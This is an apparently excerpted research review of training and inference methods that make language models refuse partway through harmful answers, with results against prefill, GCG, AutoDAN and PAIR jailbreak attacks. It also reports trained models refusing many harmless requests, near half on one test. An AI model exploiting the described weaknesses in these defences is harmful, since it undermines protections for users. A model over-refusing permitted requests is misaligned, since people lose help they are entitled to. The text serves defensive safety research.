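The approach dates from 2024. After diagnosing shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues built examples that ordinary training data lack, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Each recovery example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They kept the first k tokens of h, attached r after them, and trained the model to make r more probable at that point. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so this training does not make them more likely.

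In half of the examples k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, k was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The researchers also mixed in harmless instructions z, each paired with the original model's own answer y, to keep its normal behaviour in place. The training minimised the average of

0.2 × [−ln p(r given x and the first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−ln p(y given z)].

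The cut comes after k tokens, regardless of grammar. If sentences are 20 tokens long, only about one cut in 20 falls at the end of a sentence, and after the rest the refusal begins mid-sentence. Qi and colleagues note that the resulting text is not coherent and that people would be unlikely to write it. The examples therefore train the model directly against the pressure to finish a sentence.

They applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 sets of three texts. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after. GCG is an automated search for text to append to a request. The last two rows come from repeated sampling under varied settings, such as temperature.

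| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Harmful compliance fell below 5% after a prefill, the test most like the training examples. The largest drop came with varied sampling on the MaliciousInstruct requests. The GCG attack still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens of harmful answers, so the training changed more than the opening. General usefulness fell slightly, with the model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

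Zhang and colleagues later tested recovery training well beyond 100 tokens. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of the requests in four test sets, while the ordinary chat model almost never refused. The training therefore still has some effect at depths that Qi and colleagues' examples never reached, but the effect weakens with depth. It gave no protection against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request: harmful compliance was 94% with recovery training and 92% without it.

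The training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 prefilled tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their Llama model lost less of its safety than the original did under harmless fine-tuning, so how well recovery training survives fine-tuning may depend on the model and on whether the test includes a prefill.

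### Refusing an unfinished sentence

Recovery examples break off the model's own answer. In a 2025 workshop paper, Kim and colleagues instead trained models to refuse when the user leaves a harmful sentence unfinished. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only on complete requests and another only on unfinished ones. The table shows the two versions' answers to 210 questions that ended with a phrase announcing a method.

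| Version of the model | Harmful to the end | Harmful, then a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 41.0% | 26.2% |
| Trained on complete requests | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| Trained on unfinished requests | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The middle row clearly shows completion pressure. Training on complete requests almost eliminated answers that stayed harmful to the end, but for 43% of the questions the model still wrote something harmful before refusing. Its rate of mid-response recovery rose from 39% to 98%, although its training contained no harmful answers to recover from.

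This may be because the text reads like a complete harmful request once the model has finished the user's sentence. This version had learned to refuse such requests. If so, the training taught the model to refuse at the next sentence boundary but did not make it reach that boundary sooner.

The model trained on unfinished requests almost never started a harmful answer. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse where the grammar calls for a continuation. But the workshop paper tested only two ending phrases and doesn't report which ones it used in training, so the model may just have learned to refuse after those two.

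A July 2026 paper by the same researchers makes that reading more plausible. Kim and colleagues again trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests, but this time the requests ended with a comma, a phrase introducing an example or a phrase announcing a method. They called this training abrupt refusal tuning and accepted that it might make the model somewhat less coherent. They took the requests from a different dataset than the test questions and tested the model on all nine of their phrase types.

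Among the phrases in the training data, only the one announcing a method led to clearly fewer harmful answers and earlier refusals. Results for the others barely changed. Among phrases absent from training, the model improved on labels for numbered steps, but most of the rest led to slightly more harm and later refusals. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating a phrase that announces a method as a warning sign because it is distinctive, whereas a phrase that introduces an example is very common in harmless text.

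Oddly, the tuning reduced harmful answers less for the unfinished requests it targeted than for complete ones. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the model's tendency to keep text coherent. The layout of the training examples could also have contributed. Each unfinished request appeared under a label for the instruction, and the refusal followed a separate label for the response. Because that second label marks a boundary, the model may have learned to refuse at the start of a response and not in the middle of a sentence.

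The same tuning made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but its text deteriorated and harmful compliance rose. According to Kim and colleagues, this model tends to reinterpret harmful requests safely, and training it to use stock refusals interfered with that. They did not test this explanation, for instance by training Qwen3 on examples in its own style. Still, the result shows that a shorter refusal distance does not guarantee less harm.

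The workshop paper also tested an existing Llama 3 model whose developers had used latent adversarial training, which pushes a model's internal activity towards harmful behaviour while training it to behave safely. None of the model's answers stayed harmful. On unfinished questions announcing a method, 3.3% of its answers, or about 7 of 210, began harmfully and then turned into a refusal, compared with none on complete questions. Even this model sometimes finished the sentence before refusing, though the numbers are small.

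### Training from the hardest point in an answer

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues argue that this leaves models vulnerable later in the answer, since autoregressive consistency leads a model to continue a harmful passage wherever it appears. To test this, they cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short harmful passage, and let the model continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued without refusing.

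Their remedy, published in June 2026, draws on adversarial training, in which a model is trained on the inputs it currently handles worst. For each harmful request, it works as follows.

1. It picks 32 random positions in a refusal, cuts the refusal off at each one, and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer.
2. At each of the 32 points, it computes H, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next stretch of the harmful answer.
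3. It also computes R, the same average for a stock refusal opening. There are four such openings, and it uses whichever the model finds most probable.
4. It selects the point where H − R is largest and trains the model to write the refusal from there.

Suppose that at one point the model gives the harmful tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 and the best refusal opening −2.0, a margin of 1.5. At another point the figures are −0.6 and −0.8, a margin of only 0.2. The method trains on the point where continuing has the greatest lead over refusing, which here is the first.

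Lyu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training that always used 50 harmful tokens. They used the same 256 sets of texts for all three and gave half the training weight to harmless instructions. The table gives harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training | 25 tokens inserted in a refusal | 100 tokens inserted in a refusal | 25 tokens prefilled | 100 tokens prefilled |
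|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the hardest insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Adversarial training did much better than the simpler method when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal, but not consistently better when it came at the start. After 100 prefilled tokens at the start, Gemma-2-9B's harmful compliance was 29.2% with adversarial training and 22.6% with the simpler method. Llama-3.1-8B's was 23.1% with adversarial training and 29.0% with the simpler method.

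The insertion test may also be easier than it looks for a model trained this way, because the answer already contains part of a refusal that the model can resume. A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had written only a compliant sentence, has no refusal to resume, so the prefill columns match its situation more closely.

The figures also don't show where the refusals started. Lyu and colleagues let each model write 50 more tokens and counted the answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of refusal openings. A model that finished its harmful sentence and then refused would therefore count as safe. The search counts any answer without a listed phrase as harmful, whatever else it contains, which probably explains why their rates for ordinary training are so much higher than the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues measured on the original Llama chat model.

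The adversarially trained Llama-2 model also resisted attacks made through the request. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The rate for PAIR, which uses another language model to write the prompts, fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first implementation, not a finished defence.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

All of these methods require the model to override the pressure to finish its sentence. Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, leaves the model's weights unchanged and creates a strong boundary wherever a check is due by reinserting the markers that open the assistant's turn. They found that a model often refuses when these markers reappear partway through a harmful answer.

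In the version called Rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the turn markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original answer continues. The model never has to interrupt its sentence, because in the copy it is starting a new turn.

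A second version skips the trial text. The software runs the model once over the added markers and passes the resulting activity to a classifier that the researchers had trained to detect harmful answers, using about 600,000 samples from 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations.

The table shows how often each method stopped Gemma-2-9B's answers when 500 harmful tokens were already in place.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
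|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Classifier on the markers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Rethinking works only as well as the refusal training that the turn markers reactivate. It worked less well on DeepSeek's models, which refuse less readily, although the classifier still caught nearly all of their harmful answers. Those models evidently represented the harm but did not act on it, much like the small model in Kwon's prefill experiments.

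The classifier also held up much better under fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's answers that began with 100 prefilled harmful tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90%. Fine-tuning can apparently remove a model's tendency to refuse while leaving much of the information that the classifier uses.

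This method stops an answer without teaching the model to stop. It works only if whoever runs the model keeps the checks on, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a person who has downloaded an open model can switch them off. The classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside developers who reach a model through a company's service could use only Rethinking.

### Deciding before the first sentence

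*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) instead trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its answer. The model first writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and only then its reply. The study starts from the idea that if a few early tokens determine the course of an answer, developers can use those tokens for an explicit decision.

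The training uses reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In one version, a simple rule gives the model a reward of 1 if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and it goes on to write a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse". In another version, a separate language model judges the reply, and the trained model can also steer the user towards something safe.

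The table shows the average share of safe replies over five sets of such conversations.

| Model | Original | With the instructions only | Trained with the rule | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 60.5–66.3% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.1–71.8% | 93.4% | 87.6% |

Telling a model to write the two lines helped Qwen3 considerably and Llama only a little, so most of Llama's gain came from training. Human-written attacks remained the hardest to defend against, and between 58.5% and 75.2% of the trained models' replies to them were safe.

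Most of the protection comes from the decision line. When the researchers left it out and kept the assessment, the Llama model did worse on human-written attacks than the original model. Leaving out the assessment and keeping the decision weakened the protection much less. The researchers also overwrote the decision in 104 conversations. Even the untrained models always replied safely when the decision was changed to "refuse". When it was changed to "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

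A decision also makes refusal less dependent on chance. The researchers sampled replies to direct harmful requests at many settings. The untrained Llama model rarely switched its decision to "comply", but when it did, about two-thirds of its replies were harmful. The trained models switched to "comply" in at most 0.2% of samples.

The most relevant test for a late refusal forced the model's decision to "refuse" and then prefilled the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model's protection lasted longer and weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model soon did little better than the untrained one. Even after explicitly deciding to refuse, a model can still continue a harmful sentence that has been started for it. *ShallowDefend* excludes such prefills from its scope because it assumes that attackers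 control only the user's messages.

An assessment might still have helped Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model recognised the harm only after restating the request, and an assessment restates the request before the answer begins. Nobody has tested this on a request hidden in a puzzle, and a model that failed to solve the puzzle in its assessment would decide wrongly anyway.

### Taking text back

The loop that generates an answer only adds tokens, but the software around it can delete them. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2025), which *ShallowDefend* groups with recovery training, teaches a model to write a special reset token when its answer has gone wrong. The software then discards the partial answer, and the model starts again.

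Retraction removes one obstacle to stopping in mid-sentence, because a reset token discards the unfinished sentence instead of leaving it in the answer, as an ordinary refusal would. The pressure to finish the sentence still affects whether the model writes that token. Ordinary text contains no reset tokens, so training has to make one probable even where the next word of the sentence is nearly certain. A model could learn to write the token only after full stops, just as Claude wrote "However" only after a full stop.

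Most chat services also display an answer as the model writes it, so a user may read or copy the harmful part before the model retracts it. Retraction works best when the service holds text back until the risk of a reset has passed, but a longer wait makes the service feel slower.

### Mistaken refusals

A model that refuses more readily usually refuses more harmless requests too, and the studies differ most in what they report about this. *ShallowDefend* gives the fullest figures, on XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

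| Model and reward | XSTest refusals, before | XSTest refusals, after | XSB refusals, before | XSB refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule | 10.0% | 20.4% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge | 10.0% | 21.6% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 7.2% | 26.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, judge | 7.2% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 42.6% |

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to reconcile with refusing about half of XSB's harmless requests. Models trained on the same conversations with other methods also refused more. With one of these methods, MTSA, Qwen3 refused 38.4% of XSTest while giving fewer safe replies. Adding more harmless conversations to the training reduced mistaken refusals only slightly. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, but those tests don't use the chat format in which the model writes its assessment,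 so they would miss most of any damage.

Zhang and colleagues report far lower figures for Any-Depth Alignment. On XSTest with Gemma-2-9B, the classifier raised a false alarm on 0.4% of requests and Rethinking on 6.2%, while the model without these checks refused 14.0%. The first two figures seem to count only alarms from the checks, since a method that can only stop answers cannot make the model refuse less often. A user would also see the model's own refusals, so the total with the classifier would be between 14.0% and 14.4%.

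Their figure for recovery training, 12.8% on the same model, is ambiguous. The table presents it as a refusal rate, which would put it slightly below the ordinary model's. The text describes it as the increase over the ordinary model's rate, which would nearly double that rate, and says that recovery training substantially increases mistaken refusals. Qi and colleagues measured general usefulness, which is a weak test for mistaken refusals because few ordinary instructions sound dangerous. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues give a rate of mistaken refusals for their trained models, so nobody can tell how much of their gain comes from refusing more requests in general.

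Even a check with a low false-alarm rate can stop more harmless answers than harmful ones, because harmful requests are a small share of what people ask. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a check wrongly stops 0.2% of harmless answers. It would then stop about two harmless answers for every harmful request. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the classifier's false-alarm rate with Gemma ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

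### Broken text and harm already written

A false alarm does more harm in the middle of an answer than at the start, because the user loses a useful answer partway through a sentence. With Any-Depth Alignment, software interrupts the answer, and the text before the interruption remains fluent. Training can damage the text itself, as the Qwen3 result shows.

More harmful text reaches the user when the software checks less often. If harm begins at a random point between two checks, an average of half the interval appears before the next check, or about 50 tokens with a check every 100 and 12 with a check every 25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful tokens may get out. In their tests with adversarial requests, they checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as a failure if any check stopped the answer, however late.

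Checking more often takes more computation. Rethinking writes up to 20 trial tokens per check, so it could add 20% to the tokens generated with a check every 100 tokens, and 80% with a check every 25. The classifier takes about 25 milliseconds per check, or roughly one second for a 1,000-token answer checked every 25 tokens. Separate safety models that reread the whole answer are slower, taking nearly 500 milliseconds for one check of a 10,000-token response.

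Periodic checks might add little for an answer like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The model refused on its own after one harmful sentence, and a check every 25 tokens could easily have come too late to prevent that sentence. The method helps most when the model would otherwise finish a harmful answer.

A company that runs its own model could avoid much of the remaining harm by holding each sentence back until it is complete and has passed a check. If the model refused only after finishing a sentence, the user would not yet have seen that sentence. Kim and colleagues point out that models that anyone can download have no reliable filter of this kind, which is why the researchers want the ability to stop to be part of the model. So far, the training methods for this have either transferred poorly to new phrasings or been tested without measuring where in the answer the refusal occurs.
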